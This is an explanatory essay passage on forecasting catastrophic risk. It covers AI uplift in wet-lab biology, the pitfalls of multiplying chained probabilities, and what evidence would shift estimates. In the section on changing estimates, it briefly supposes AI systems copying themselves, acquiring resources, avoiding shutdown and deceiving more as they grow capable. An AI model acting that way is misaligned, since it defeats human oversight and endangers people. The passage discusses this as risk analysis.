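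In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of Active Site's laboratory trial of beginners with and without AI. The median forecaster expected 27 percent of the AI group to succeed, but only about 5 percent did. Virologists were the furthest off, at 40 percent. After participants learned the results and saw one another's forecasts, their median estimate for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, and the range of their answers narrowed considerably.

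### From any catastrophe to the full scenario

A scenario with a protected elite needs several things to happen together. Suppose that the chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent, that it kills most people in 50 percent of cases, that some people survive in 40 percent of those, and that the survivors are mainly an elite in 20 percent of what remains. These values are invented. The chance of the full scenario is then

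0.10 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.004,

or 0.4 percent, which is 25 times lower than the chance of a catastrophe. The same numbers give a 3 percent chance of extinction and a 2 percent chance that most people die and anyone at all survives. Adding a 75 percent chance that the survivors struggle to rebuild would lower the 0.4 percent to 0.3.

As with the shelter plan, multiplying misleads if the forecaster ignores links between the steps. Suppose that half of the catastrophes come from a superintelligence, which kills most people 90 percent of the time and then leaves survivors in only 10 percent of cases. The other half are pandemics, which kill most people 10 percent of the time and then leave survivors in 70 percent of cases. The simple averages are 50 and 40 percent, as before. But nine-tenths of the catastrophes that kill most people now come from the superintelligence, so the correct chance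 of survivors is

(0.9 × 0.10) + (0.1 × 0.70) = 0.16.

Using 16 percent instead of 40 lowers the final result from 0.4 to 0.16 percent. Dependence can also raise the result, because if almost everyone without a shelter dies, the few survivors are more likely to be an elite.

Multiplying a long series of probabilities can also understate a risk, because small underestimates compound. Adding ten percentage points to each of Carlsmith's first five figures raises the overall probability from 5 to 12 percent. Reviewers of his report who made their own estimates gave overall probabilities from well under 0.001 percent to more than 75 percent.

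A single chain of steps also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith's steps, for example, do not cover people using an obedient AI to make a weapon. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that blocking an essential step lowers the risk from one route, but other routes and shared weaknesses may remain. If three separate routes each had a 0.4 percent chance of leading to the full scenario, the total chance would be about 1.2 percent.

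### What would change the estimates

One of the strongest warnings about AI would be a test showing that a system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without help. Deception that grew worse as models became more capable would also raise the estimated risk, especially if companies released those models anyway. The estimate would rise too if AI systems designed better successors with little human help, taking less time with each one. OpenAI's October 2026 mathematical results show great ability, but Klainerman argues that such results do not by themselves demonstrate self-sustaining acceleration.

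The estimate should fall if researchers find an alignment method that keeps working as AI systems become more capable, or if governments show they can stop a dangerous release. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Such an event could raise or lower the estimated risk of a larger catastrophe, depending on how governments responded. Strict controls would make later catastrophes less likely, but if governments did almost nothing, that would be evidence against the hope that small disasters will prompt them to prevent large ones.

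For biology, the most informative step would be to repeat the laboratory trial with current models. When Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to suppose that 25 percent of the AI group and only 5 percent of the internet group succeeded, their median estimate for a large outbreak rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. It rose to 1.3 percent if half of the participants succeeded. The forecasters expected only 7 percent of an AI group to succeed in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030, so either result would surprise them.

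Safeguards could offset much of that danger. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the yearly risk rose to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4 percent if AI companies made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to check customers and orders. Teran (2026) reports in *AIxBio Horizon Scan* on the first serious bipartisan bill in the United States to require such checks. Passing and enforcing it should lower the estimate, though a determined buyer might still order from a country without such a law.

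Mirror bacteria are probably at least a decade away, so we can learn almost nothing about them from a forecast for 2028. If someone built an ordinary living cell from separate parts, the danger would be closer. If experiments showed that bacteria grow very poorly on mirror nutrients, or that the immune system reacts strongly to whole sets of mirror molecules, a global die-off would be less likely even if someone eventually made the organism.
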